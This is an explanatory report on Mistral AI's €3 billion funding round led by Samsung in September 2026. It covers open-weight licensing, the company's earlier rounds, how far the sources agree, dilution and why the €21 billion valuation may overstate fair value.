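# Mistral's €3 billion funding round of September 2026: how to judge the deal, its investors and its €21 billion valuation

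## Background: Mistral, open-weight models and how start-ups sell shares

Mistral AI is an artificial intelligence company based in Paris that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its customers, mostly businesses and governments, pay for the models, the computing to run them and help putting them to use. On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced that investors led by Samsung Electronics, the South Korean electronics and chip maker, had bought €3 billion of new shares at a price that valued the company at more than €21 billion.

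Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, had spent nearly three years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Lample, the chief scientist, had helped create LLaMA, the language model that Facebook's parent company, Meta, unveiled that February. Lacroix, the chief technology officer, had been a researcher at Meta, according to École Polytechnique, the French engineering school.

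At first the founders' experience was most of what the company had to offer. In June 2023, with no product and with employees who had started only days before, Mistral raised €105 million. Antoine Moyroud of Lightspeed Venture Partners, the American firm that led the investment, put the number of people in the world with comparable experience at 80 to 100, as The Irish Times reported in *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023). (Counting from April, the company was in fact more than six weeks old.)

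Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, according to the timeline in its *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*. The company later added a chatbot, a business that rents out computing power (Mistral Compute, June 2025) and a set of tools customers use to build their own models (Forge, March 2026). Its published client list includes the banks HSBC and BNP Paribas, the carmaker Stellantis and the French defence ministry.

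### Open-weight models

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly each part of the model's network influences the next. Mistral Large 3, the company's largest model until October 2026, has 675 billion of them. Running the weights takes a fairly small amount of code, and anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

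The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps it on its own servers or a cloud partner's, and customers send their questions there over the internet. A bank that uses a closed model therefore sends its documents to somebody else's computers, and the supplier can raise the price, retire the model or cut the bank off. Being cut off is a current worry in Europe after the US government limited foreign access to two advanced models from the American company Anthropic in June 2026. A bank that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to the supplier.

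The bank may give up some capability in exchange. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gap may not matter at all for sorting insurance claims, but it could matter a great deal for difficult software work.

"Open" also has several meanings, which makes it easy to misjudge Mistral. The digital ministers of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, have proposed labels to distinguish them. "Open Source AI" comes with its weights, its training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of it. "Open Weights AI" comes with the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that doesn't restrict use. If the licence does restrict use, for instance by barring some commercial users, the label is "Weights Available AI".

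Mistral has released models of both the last two kinds, and it keeps some others closed. Large 3 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era*. Mistral AI released another downloadable model under a stricter licence. A company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month may not use that model without a commercial licence, which Mistral can refuse. That threshold is equivalent to $240 million a year, and HSBC and Stellantis are far above it. The customers Mistral most wants may therefore still need a signed contract to use a model that is free to download. When Mistral AI introduced an earlier restricted licence in 2024, it explained that partners were building high-margin products on its models and that this did not always contribute to its own success. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular Mistral model is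 open has to read that model's licence.

Even when the licence is free, a customer who downloads a model still has most of the work to do. At one byte per weight, a common format, Large 3 takes up 675 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the customer needs at least five of them to hold the model, and more to serve many employees at once. Someone then has to adapt the model to the customer's documents, connect it to old internal systems, satisfy the compliance department and repeat much of this when a better model appears. Mensch told TNW, in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, that this was "the real problem" for organisations.

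Some of these customers have reason not to hand the whole job to a closed supplier, because they hold data that they cannot easily send outside, such as bank records, designs for unreleased products or military files. A 2026 paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, found that running models locally can help organisations keep control of sensitive data and depend less on outside providers, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The paper left the risks of openness for later research, so it covers only one side of the question.

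Competition pushed Mistral towards this business too. In December 2024 and January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released open models that were cheaper and more capable than Mistral's. According to *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, by the research firm Sacra, that was when Mistral shifted from competing as an open-model laboratory to selling private installations, tools and help with running models on customers' own servers. The move makes sense because a bank can replace a free model more easily than it can replace engineers who know its systems. But those engineers are expensive, and a company that sells their time cannot grow as cheaply as one that sells only software.

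### Training and inference

Training a model and using it are separate costs. Training starts with weights that are close to random. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over a very large body of text, then train the model further on particular skills. For the most advanced systems, the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

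Mistral has worked on a smaller scale. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, as eWeek reported. One H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 3,000 of them need about 2.1 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling and the rest of the servers, and 100,000 would need 70. (The number of chips says little about the total cost unless one also knows how long they ran.)

Inference is the use of the finished model. The model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of one, and each piece takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight used. Large 3 uses only about 41 billion of its 675 billion weights at a time, so each piece takes some 80 billion operations and an answer of a thousand pieces takes some 80 trillion. That is a tiny fraction of what a training run takes. But the developer pays for training once, before any sales, and pays for inference with every question, so the cost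 of inference grows with the number of users. Reasoning models cost even more to run because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

Both jobs run on the same sort of hardware, so AI companies talk about "compute" as a single thing to buy. Mistral pays for the chips and electricity used for inference when a customer uses its servers, but not when the customer downloads a model and runs it in its own building. Two contracts of equal value can therefore leave Mistral with very different costs.

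### Equity, debt and the terms of a round

A company that needs money for chips before its sales can pay for them can sell shares or borrow. Suppose a company has 8 million shares, all owned by its founders. If it creates 2 million new shares and sells them to investors at €10 each, it raises €20 million.

That sale is a funding round. The first substantial round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. One investor, the lead, negotiates the €10 price and the other terms, and usually buys a large part of the shares, say €12 million worth. The other investors then buy on the same terms. A round can also have co-leads, who share the role.

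The company now has 10 million shares, worth €100 million at €10 each. This is the post-money valuation. The pre-money valuation is €80 million, the value of the founders' 8 million shares at the same price. The founders still have all their shares, but their stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution. Investors paid only €20 million. Headlines tend to give the €100 million figure, which is not the amount of money the company has or a sum that anyone offered for the whole company.

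Shares are equity, so the investors own a fifth of the company, and it doesn't have to pay their money back. If the company had taken on debt instead, borrowing the €20 million at 8%, it would owe €1.6 million a year in interest and eventually the €20 million itself, but the founders would still own the whole company. If the company is one day worth €1 billion, the shareholders' fifth is worth €200 million, while a lender would get only its loan back with interest. If the company fails, a lender is repaid before the shareholders from whatever is left.

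Press reports often use "raised" for both equity and debt. Mistral's round of June 2024 is generally given as €600 million, but only €468 million of it was equity and the other €132 million was debt, according to van Best (2024) in *Mistral AI raises €600 million needed to realise AI ambitions*, citing the Financial Times. The $830 million that Mistral raised in March 2026 for a data centre near Paris was all debt, from seven banks, according to SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026). The banks received no shares, and the deal set no valuation for Mistral.

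### The rounds before September 2026

Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists four earlier rounds. The last column below shows roughly how much of the company the new shares made up, calculated as in the invented example by dividing the new equity by the post-money valuation.

| Date | Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead | New shares as part of the company |
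|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed | €105 million | €240 million | Lightspeed | 44% |
| December 2023 | Series A | €385 million | €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | 19% |
| June 2024 | Series B | €600 million, of which €468 million equity | €5.8 billion | General Catalyst, DST Global | 8% |
| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML | 15% |

Some of these valuations are better sourced than others. The Financial Times reported the seed-round valuation, citing unnamed people close to the company. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that acted for investors, gave the Series A and B valuations in *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023) and *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2024). The 2024 notice gives the Series B amount as €595 million, a difference too small to matter here. The Series C valuation appears in *Mistral AI raises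 €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), an announcement from Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.

The seed valuation is hard to reconcile with van Best's description of the three founders as still the majority shareholders after the Series B. If new investors took 44% in June 2023 and 19% of the enlarged company that December, the original owners held about 45% before the Series B and about 42% after it. Van Best may mean that the founders were the largest group of owners, or their shares may carry extra votes, or the €240 million valuation may be too low. The public figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they are a weak basis for any statement about who controls Mistral.

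ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, is the best-documented example of what a lead investor gets. It put in €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion and received about 11% of Mistral "on a fully diluted basis", ASML (2025) announced. This means the total includes shares that do not exist yet but that holders of options and similar rights could claim. The percentage matches the valuation, since €1.3 billion is 11.1% of €11.7 billion. ASML also got a seat on Mistral's advisory strategic committee and signed a long-term agreement to explore using Mistral's models in its products and operations. The lead investor was therefore also a business partner, which a venture capital firm would not normally be. American venture firms had led or co-led all three earlier rounds.

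The four earlier rounds raised about €2.8 billion in total, slightly less than the €3 billion raised in September 2026. Several early backers have kept buying shares, including Bpifrance, the French state-backed investment bank, which joined the seed round and invested again in 2024 and 2025. Sources disagree about when Samsung first invested. Van Best lists it among the companies that joined the 2024 Series B, but Landauro and Howcroft of Reuters report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that it first invested in September 2026. Both could be right if a different Samsung company made the 2024 investment.

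## What was agreed in September 2026 and what was not disclosed

Mistral, whose shares don't trade on any exchange, announced the round in a short post on its website. By contrast, a listed company normally has to publish a long document about its finances before it sells €3 billion of shares to the public. Most of what outsiders know about the round comes from Mistral's post, a few statements by investors and lawyers, and unnamed people who spoke to newspapers.

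The parties' own statements are the best of these sources. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* gives the amount, the valuation and the names of the investors. Samsung (2026) also published a statement, as did Lepke, Braun and colleagues at EQT, the Swedish investment firm that manages the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. These statements are reliable on points that the other side would dispute if they were wrong, such as the €3 billion. They are much less reliable on boasts that no investor had to agree to, such as Mistral AI's claim to be the only company in the world building the "full stack" of models, computing and products.

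The next sources are notices from law firms, whose value depends partly on whom each firm advised. Orrick advised Mistral, and its notice adds little because whole sentences match Mistral's post word for word. The notice from Latham & Watkins is a better check because the firm advised two of the investors, General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz. It gives the same amount, the same lead investors and a post-money valuation of €21 billion.

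News agencies can add facts through on-the-record interviews. Landauro and Howcroft of Reuters learned from Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, that Microsoft had not taken part, which is not in Mistral's post. Reports from unnamed sources rank last, though they are the only evidence for some things, including how much Samsung may have paid. Articles that only repeat the announcement, such as Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI*, don't count as extra confirmation.

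### From the first reports to the announcement

On 14 June, Servan (2026) wrote in *Mistral AI* that the company was discussing a round of about €3 billion and that nothing was final. Bloomberg had reported a valuation of €20 billion and preliminary talks, according to a French article excerpted in Autobound's *Mistral AI* (2026). Autobound supplies company news to sales teams, and its page shows why summaries need checking. The excerpt about the share sale appears under a headline about the $830 million that Mistral borrowed in March, with a date of 3 August, so a reader could easily mistake the entry for news of a new loan.

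On 22 July the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Samsung was in talks to invest in Mistral at a valuation of roughly €20 billion (Reuters, *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation*). *Samsung in talks to back Mistral’s Series D, say reports* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2026) cites a separate source with direct knowledge who confirmed the talks, but it doesn't report that the source confirmed the amount or the price. Sifted, which published that article, had already reported that EQT might lead or co-lead the round through the Scaleup Europe Fund. Neither Samsung nor Mistral would confirm anything at the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Samsung reportedly in talks to back Mistral at €20bn valuation*).

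Mistral announced the round on the morning of 8 September. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) went online at 8:03 Paris time. *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral* (Han, 2026) reports that Samsung and Mistral exchanged an investment agreement later that day at the Élysée Palace, in front of the presidents of France and South Korea. Samsung's statement is dated 9 September, probably because of the time difference. Han's article appeared at 1 a.m. on the 9th in Seoul, which was 6 p.m. on the 8th in Paris.

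The summer's unnamed sources were therefore right about the size of the round and about Samsung and the Scaleup Europe Fund. They were a little low on the valuation, which ended up more than €1 billion above the reported figure. This record is a reason to take their figure for Samsung's investment seriously, but Samsung's share of the round could have changed as well.

### Who invested

Mistral AI names 23 investors.

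| Role | Investors |
|---|---|
| Lead | Samsung Electronics |
| Co-leads | Scaleup Europe Fund; PSG Equity, a US investment firm |
| New investors | Advent, a US private equity firm; funds and accounts managed by BlackRock, the US asset manager; the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg |
| Existing investors | Leads and co-leads of earlier rounds: Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), General Catalyst, DST Global and ASML; banks: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas CIB and Belfius; others: Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures, Index Ventures, Korelya Capital, Eurazeo, Carmignac, Headline, Hillspire and the Solar fund of Phoenix Court |

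TNW reported that PSG had been a shareholder since the Series C of September 2025. Luxembourg was a partner before it became a shareholder. Its ministers signed an agreement with Mistral on 17 June 2025 under which the company would open offices there (Government of Luxembourg, *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership*, 2025).

The list of investors doesn't show how much each one put in. An existing investor that "participated" may have invested €1 million or €500 million. BlackRock's "funds and accounts" hold its clients' money, so "BlackRock bought a stake" is shorthand.

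The names also don't show where a fund's money comes from. Korelya Capital is a French firm, but it made its 2024 investment in Mistral through a fund whose main backer was Naver, a South Korean internet company, according to *French Mistral Valued at 33 Trillion* (Park, 2026; the figure is in Korean won). Hanwha, another South Korean group, invested in Mistral through a venture fund run by its US subsidiary, and its name isn't on the list. Sorting the 23 names by nationality is therefore an unreliable way to work out how European the money is.

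Park's article also clears up most of the confusion over when Samsung first invested. Samsung Venture Investment, the group's venture capital arm, took part in the 2024 round, and Samsung Electronics, the group's largest company, led the 2026 round. Landauro and Howcroft's statement that Samsung was investing for the first time is therefore true only of Samsung Electronics, not of the group as a whole.

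### What Mistral plans to do with the money

The announcement only briefly describes how Mistral AI will use the money. The company plans to spend it on frontier research, meaning work on models at or near the highest capability available, and on more computing capacity to train them. It also plans to expand its infrastructure and grow commercially and abroad. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the funds would power Mistral's models and go into frontier research. Lepke and colleagues mention research, infrastructure and international growth.

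None of them gives an amount or a date for any of the stated uses. Mistral could spend €2.5 billion on data centres, or most of the money on researchers and sales offices, and either would fit the description. A customer can't tell from this whether the round will produce better models.

### Where the accounts differ

Published accounts differ on who led the round. Mistral AI, Orrick and Latham & Watkins all say Samsung led, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG as co-leads. Landauro and Howcroft wrote that the three led jointly. Lepke and colleagues wrote that the Scaleup Europe Fund was co-leading "together with Samsung" and didn't mention PSG. These differences probably don't reflect a dispute, because "lead" is a customary title that investors like to have and has no fixed legal meaning. But they leave it unclear who negotiated the price. Mistral's wording is the safest because the other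 side's lawyers also used it.

Sources also differ on the valuation. Mistral AI put it at "more than €21 billion", Landauro and Howcroft at "around" €21 billion, and Journal du Net at €21.3 billion. The last figure is consistent with Mistral's wording but does not appear in the statements from Mistral, Samsung or EQT. The gap is only about 1.4%, so €21 billion is accurate enough for most purposes, though not for conclusions that depend on the decimal.

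Small differences in wording matter more in the claim that the round set a record. Mistral AI called it the largest equity fundraising round ever completed by a "European technology company". Landauro and Howcroft's report narrowed this to a "privately owned" European technology firm. IO+'s *Mistral raises €3 billion for the development of European AI* (2026) dropped the word "equity" and called it the largest funding round of any kind.

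These are three different claims. If a listed European technology company had once sold €4 billion of new shares, the Reuters version could still be true, but Mistral's would be false if such a sale counts as a fundraising round. If a private company had instead borrowed €4 billion, only the IO+ version would be in doubt.

Other errors come from confusing the round with something larger or smaller. Han's headline correctly describes Samsung as leading a 4.7 trillion won investment, the value of the whole €3 billion round. But the article then calls Samsung's own investment the largest in the history of European technology companies, which credits Samsung with money that also came from 22 other investors.

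Dollar figures can also mislead, because similar figures have been used for different totals. In the Oman Observer's *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift*, $3.5 billion is the size of the September round. When Leprince-Ringuet wrote in July that Mistral had raised more than $3.5 billion, she was counting all the debt and equity it had raised up to then.

### Terms that nobody has published

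As of early December 2026, the companies and their lawyers had not disclosed how much each investor paid, what class of shares the investors received, what special rights came with the shares, or whether anyone got a seat on Mistral's board. They also had not said whether existing shareholders sold any of their own shares.

Private companies often don't disclose the price or size of an investor's stake, but ASML disclosed both when it led Mistral's previous round. Lo Nostro (2025), in *ASML becomes biggest Mistral investor in boost to Europe's AI ambitions*, reported that day that ASML had become Mistral's main shareholder. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, would take its seat on Mistral's strategic committee. Samsung has described its holding only as a "strategic equity stake".

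Even so, Samsung has probably not overtaken ASML. If ASML had bought nothing in September, the new shares would have reduced its stake from about 11% to about 9.5%, worth some €2 billion at the new price. Samsung would have had to supply two thirds of the round to match that, and ASML did buy more shares. (This assumes that ASML had not sold any in the meantime.)

The class of shares affects who gets paid if a company is later sold at a low price. Suppose the invented company from the background section, whose investors paid €20 million for a fifth of it, is sold for €50 million. With ordinary shares, the investors receive €10 million and the founders €40 million. But start-up investors often get preferred shares, which typically let them take their money back first. In this case they would receive €20 million and the founders only €30 million. If Samsung and the other investors hold preferred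 shares like these, they paid partly for that protection, and an employee's ordinary share in Mistral is worth less than one of theirs.

Special rights could matter most to governments. An investor might, for instance, be able to veto a sale of the company or match any rival offer for it. Such a right could give a holder of 5% more influence over Mistral's future than a holder of 10% without one. There is no public evidence that any investor in this round has such a right, but public documents don't rule it out.

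Founders and early employees of successful start-ups often sell some of their shares to the new investors, and that money goes to the sellers, not the company. Mistral AI wrote that the company "has raised" €3 billion, which most naturally means that Mistral receives all of it and that any sales by existing shareholders are additional. The announcement doesn't specify whether the investors paid at once or will pay in instalments.

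### What company filings could add

French company filings could settle some of these points. Mistral AI is a simplified joint-stock company, number 952 418 325 in the Paris commercial register, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*. Such companies must file any capital increase with the register, and a notice then appears in BODACC, the official gazette for company announcements.

A BODACC notice of a capital increase contains very little. *Annonce n° 2824* (2026), about an unrelated company called Numeris, gives the company's address, its capital of €9,995.80 and the fact that the capital had increased. It does not name the investors or give the price they paid. The €9,995.80 is nominal capital, which is the number of shares multiplied by a small face value. Whatever investors pay above the face value goes into a separate account, so a notice for Mistral would show a figure far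 below €3 billion without contradicting the size of the round. At a valuation of €21 billion, the investors got one new share for every six old ones. If the face value had not changed, the notice should therefore show that the September round raised Mistral's nominal capital by about a sixth.

A search of the gazette finds no notice of that increase. It does return BODACC's *Annonce n° 1613* (2026), about a company called Mistral Compute 9, which has a capital of €1 and replaced Mensch as its president with another company, Mistral Compute Holding. That notice is unrelated to the September round, so results found by name need to be checked against the register number. French business coverage since September doesn't seem to have provided the missing information either.

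A notice is less useful than the documents behind it. A French company that issues preferred shares has to describe their rights in its articles of association, which anyone can obtain from the register. Board seats and vetoes are often set out in a separate, private shareholders' agreement.

Samsung Electronics is a listed company, so its quarterly reports may also disclose details of the deal. It posted its *2026 1Q Interim Business Report* (2026) on 29 May, two months after the quarter ended. On the same schedule, its third-quarter report would appear around the end of November. If the purchase closed by 30 September, that report may list the Mistral stake and what Samsung paid for it.

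## What the €21 billion valuation means

Samsung's accounts may eventually show what it paid for its stake. The public figures, €3 billion raised at a €21 billion valuation, are enough to calculate how much the round diluted existing shareholders.

The €21 billion post-money valuation includes the €3 billion Mistral just raised, so the pre-money valuation is about €18 billion. The pre-money figure is the better one to compare with Mistral's sales, because it excludes cash that has only just arrived. The investors in the round bought about 14.3% of the company (€3 billion divided by €21 billion). Newcomers own less than that, because 18 of the 23 investors already had Mistral shares and bought some of the new ones.

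These calculations assume that all €3 billion bought new shares, as Mistral's announcement implies. If €500 million had gone to employees selling existing shares, the company would have received only €2.5 billion, and the pre-money valuation would be €18.5 billion.

### How much an existing share gained

Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record 3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) and TNW both described the valuation as nearly doubling in a year. It rose about 79%, from €11.7 billion to €21 billion, but part of that rise is the money investors put in. If Mistral had sold €3 billion of shares at the 2025 price, its post-money valuation would have risen 26%, to €14.7 billion, without any increase in the value of each share.

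The gain on an existing share is the increase from the 2025 post-money valuation to the 2026 pre-money valuation, because both cover the same shares. Suppose Mistral had 117 million shares after the 2025 round, each worth €100. (The number of shares is invented, but any other gives the same percentages.) In September 2026 those shares were worth €18 billion, or about €154 each, a gain of about 54%. At that price, €3 billion buys 19.5 million new shares, bringing the total to 136.5 million shares worth €21 billion.

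The true gain may be somewhat lower. Mistral's valuations seem to be fully diluted, as ASML's stake is. A fully diluted share count normally includes options a company has set aside for employees but not yet granted, and investors often ask a company to enlarge this pool before they buy. If Mistral had added 6 million options to the 117 million shares, the €18 billion would have been spread over 123 million shares, or about €146 each, and the gain would have been 46%. Mistral has not said whether it changed the pool. Any shares it issued to buy other companies would also have lowered the gain.

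The same calculation works for the earlier rounds, counting only the €468 million of equity in the 2024 one.

| Period | Rise in post-money valuation | Rise in price of an existing share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to June 2024 | 190% | 167% |
| June 2024 to September 2025 | 102% | 72% |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 79% | 54% |

Mistral's shares have been gaining value at much the same pace since mid-2024. The rise in the last row is smaller than the 72% in the row above because it covers twelve months rather than fifteen, and 72% in fifteen months is about 55% a year.

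Currencies can also cause confusion. TechRepublic's *Europe's Most Valuable AI Startup Now, Thanks to €1.3 Billion Investment* gave the pre-money valuation of the 2025 round as €10 billion, or about $11.7 billion. The post-money valuation happened to be €11.7 billion, or about $13.7 billion. Comparing $11.7 billion with the $24 billion in Landauro and Howcroft's headline can make Mistral's value appear to have more than doubled, but the first figure is pre-money and the second is post-money.

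### What happened to existing stakes

The new shares make up a seventh of Mistral, so existing shareholders who bought none of them saw their percentage fall by a seventh. A 10% stake, for example, became about 8.6%. The stake still rose in value, from €1.17 billion at the 2025 price to €1.8 billion at the new one. To stay at 10%, the holder had to buy a tenth of the new shares for €300 million, which is more than many venture funds could put into a single company.

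Outsiders can estimate what the round meant for ASML's stake in Mistral. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, in ASML's 2025 annual report, gives that stake as about 11%. Keeping it at 11.1% through the new round would have cost ASML about €333 million. ASML invested an undisclosed amount, so its stake is probably between 9.5% and 11.1%. Whatever the exact figure, the shares it bought in 2025 have gained about €700 million on paper in a year.

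### Why €21 billion is not a market price

Mistral's share price comes from one negotiation, between the company and a small group of investors, over a seventh of its shares. The €21 billion valuation is calculated as if each of the other shares, which nobody bid for, were worth as much as a new one. On a stock exchange, by contrast, owners can usually sell a share for close to its quoted price on any working day.

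That is wrong if the new shares carry rights that the old ones lack, as preferred shares often do. Mistral's terms are not public, so suppose that in a sale only the September investors can choose between taking back their €3 billion before anyone else gets paid and taking a seventh of the price like ordinary shareholders.

| Sale price of the company | September investors, with ordinary shares | September investors, with money back first | Everyone else, if they get money back first |
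|---|---|---|---|
| €42 billion | €6 billion | €6 billion | €36 billion |
| €21 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | €18 billion |
| €10.5 billion | €1.5 billion | €3 billion | €7.5 billion |
| €3.5 billion | €0.5 billion | €3 billion | €0.5 billion |

If the company loses half its value, the September investors lose nothing and the other shareholders lose 58%. A new share is therefore worth more than an old one from the start, and multiplying the new share's price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

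In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) estimated how overvalued 135 American "unicorns" were. Unicorns are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The researchers used legal filings to establish what each class of share would receive in a sale or a stock-market listing. They then calculated what the whole company had to be worth for the newest shares, with all their protections, to be worth what investors had paid for them. Their mathematics is close to what traders use to price options.

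Suppose, for example, that Mistral is equally likely to be sold for €31.5 billion or for €1.5 billion, and that the September investors get their money back first. At the high price they take a seventh, which is €4.5 billion. At the low price they take all €1.5 billion, because it is less than they are owed. Their average is €3 billion, so that is a fair price for their shares (ignoring interest). But the average value of the whole company is €16.5 billion, so a reported valuation of €21 billion would be 27% too high.

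In the 2019 revision of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and that 14 of the 135 companies were valued at more than double their fair value. In the 2017 version, the average was 50% and every company was overvalued, by between 5% and 250%. Common shares, which founders and employees typically hold, were overvalued by 58%. Of the companies, 32% had put their latest investors ahead of all the others, 24% had let them veto a listing at a low price and 14% had guaranteed them a return in a listing. In a survey that the two researchers ran with colleagues, 91% of venture capitalists thought unicorns were overvalued.

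The paper's main example is Square, an American payments company that sold 9.7 million shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. The financial press reported that Square was worth $6 billion, which is that price multiplied by all 388 million shares and options. But Square had promised the buyers at least $18.56 worth of shares for each one they held if it went public. When it went public in November 2015 at $9 a share, the buyers received enough extra shares to come out 20% ahead, even though the share price was 42% below what they had paid.

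Gornall and Strebulaev estimated Square's fair value in October 2014 at $2.2 billion. That may be too low, since those 388 million shares would have been worth about $3.5 billion even at $9 each, though a year of growth could also explain the difference. Both figures are far below $6 billion.

Generous terms for new investors can even hide a fall in a company's value. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, the rocket company SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, but it promised the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's value had fallen by 67%. Likewise, the 54% rise in Mistral's share price reliably measures the gain in value of older shares only if the September investors got much the same terms as the 2025 investors.

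It is tempting to apply the 48% to Mistral, which would give a value of about €14 billion. But the average comes from American companies of about a decade ago, individual results varied enormously, and a right simply to get the money back once distorts a valuation much less than a promise to double it. Without Mistral's terms, nobody outside the deal can say how far below €21 billion the fair value lies, or whether it is below at all. (If every share carries the same rights, the whole adjustment disappears.)

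The uncertainty matters most to people who own or want to buy ordinary shares. Many of Square's employees had options to buy a share for $9.11. An employee who subtracted that from $15.46 would have valued each option at about $6.34, more than twice the $2.85 from Gornall and Strebulaev's model. Somebody with Mistral options would make the same mistake if they started from the September price without checking what rights came with the shares sold at that price.

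A journalist could also mistake a fund's accounts for independent evidence of the price. Gornall and Strebulaev found that investment funds commonly value all their shares in a private company at the price of its newest shares, even when their own have weaker rights. If one of Mistral's investors reports a higher value for its stake this winter, the investor may only be copying the September price.

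### What a stock-market listing would test

A stock market listing would let many more investors, including those with no business ties to Mistral, decide what they could pay for its shares. Mistral would have to publish audited accounts and describe the rights attached to those shares. Preferred shares also normally convert into ordinary shares at a listing. Once all the shares carry the same rights, multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives the market value of the company's equity.

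Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft in September that a listing was "always of course an optionality for us" but that the timing was "still up in the air". He added that Mistral was not in discussions about one at the time. The September investors therefore have no date by which they can expect to sell on an exchange. Investors usually want a lower price or stronger protection in return for that uncertainty, and a reader cannot tell from the €21 billion valuation alone whether these investors got either.

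## Why Samsung led the round and what it gets

Samsung may care less than a purely financial investor about the price of its shares and when it can sell them, because its chip division is going to use Mistral's models and because Samsung makes memory chips that AI servers need. This makes its investment harder to interpret. A fund that puts in €500 million presumably thinks the shares are worth that, but part of the same investment by Samsung could be going towards good service or future orders. It helps to consider separately what Samsung gets as a customer, as a supplier and as a shareholder, and whether it needed the shares to get each benefit.

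### Samsung as a customer

Samsung Electronics' chip division makes memory chips and processors, and runs a foundry, which manufactures chips designed by other companies. Samsung will adapt Mistral Large to the division's data and run the resulting models on its own premises, where it wants them to help detect defects and tune equipment. According to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026), the work will proceed in stages at design and manufacturing sites and may eventually extend to Samsung's customers and partners. Neither account gives a date, a number of factories or a price for Mistral's services.

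Samsung has legal as well as commercial reasons to keep the models in-house. Park Ji-eun (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대* that the division's designs and processes include many "national core technologies" protected by Korean law. Companies need government approval to export some of these technologies and have to report exports of others, so sending process data to an AI supplier's servers abroad could be a legal problem even if nobody stole it. If the data were stolen, a competitor could use Samsung's temperatures, gases and timings to skip years of experiments.

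Those data are useful because making a chip takes hundreds of steps over several months. Machines add layers to a disc of silicon, called a wafer, print patterns on the layers with light and etch parts away. The yield is the share of chips that work at the end. A test may not reveal a fault until weeks after the step that caused it, and by then many more wafers have gone through the same machine.

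Suppose a test finds a ring of dead chips near the edge of each wafer from one production line. Image-recognition software can classify the pattern, and statistical software can show that most of the affected wafers passed through the same etching machine. A language model could then search years of maintenance logs and incident reports, find a report of a similar ring caused by a worn part two years earlier, and suggest a check for an engineer to run. Without the model, the engineer may have to remember that report or find it by hand.

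In this example the language model does only the last part of the work. Samsung didn't explain in its announcement how it will divide the work between Mistral Large and more specialised models, so the claim that "Mistral detects defects in Samsung's chips" may be an exaggeration. A language model can also give a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and stopping a healthy machine is expensive, so Samsung will need to record how often the model's suggestions are right.

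Even a small improvement in yields would be worth a lot to Samsung. Its memory revenue was 336 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026, and its memory production lines ran at 100% of available time, according to Park Ji-eun's *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (2026), which summarises Samsung's third-quarter report. If better yields had given Samsung 1% more memory chips to sell at the same prices, its revenue would have been about 3.4 trillion won higher, or about €2.1 billion at the rate of roughly 1,570 won to the euro that Korean newspapers used for the round. There is no public evidence that Mistral's models can achieve a 1% gain, and established memory lines may have little waste left to remove, but a 0.1% gain would still have added more than €200 million.

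This is a good reason to use Mistral's models, but not yet a reason to buy its shares, since Samsung could have downloaded Large 3 for free and hired Mistral's engineers to adapt it, as other customers do. Owning shares might get Samsung more of those engineers' time. The investment also helps keep in business a supplier that Samsung may depend on for years. Samsung says only that the stake supports "long-term technology collaboration".

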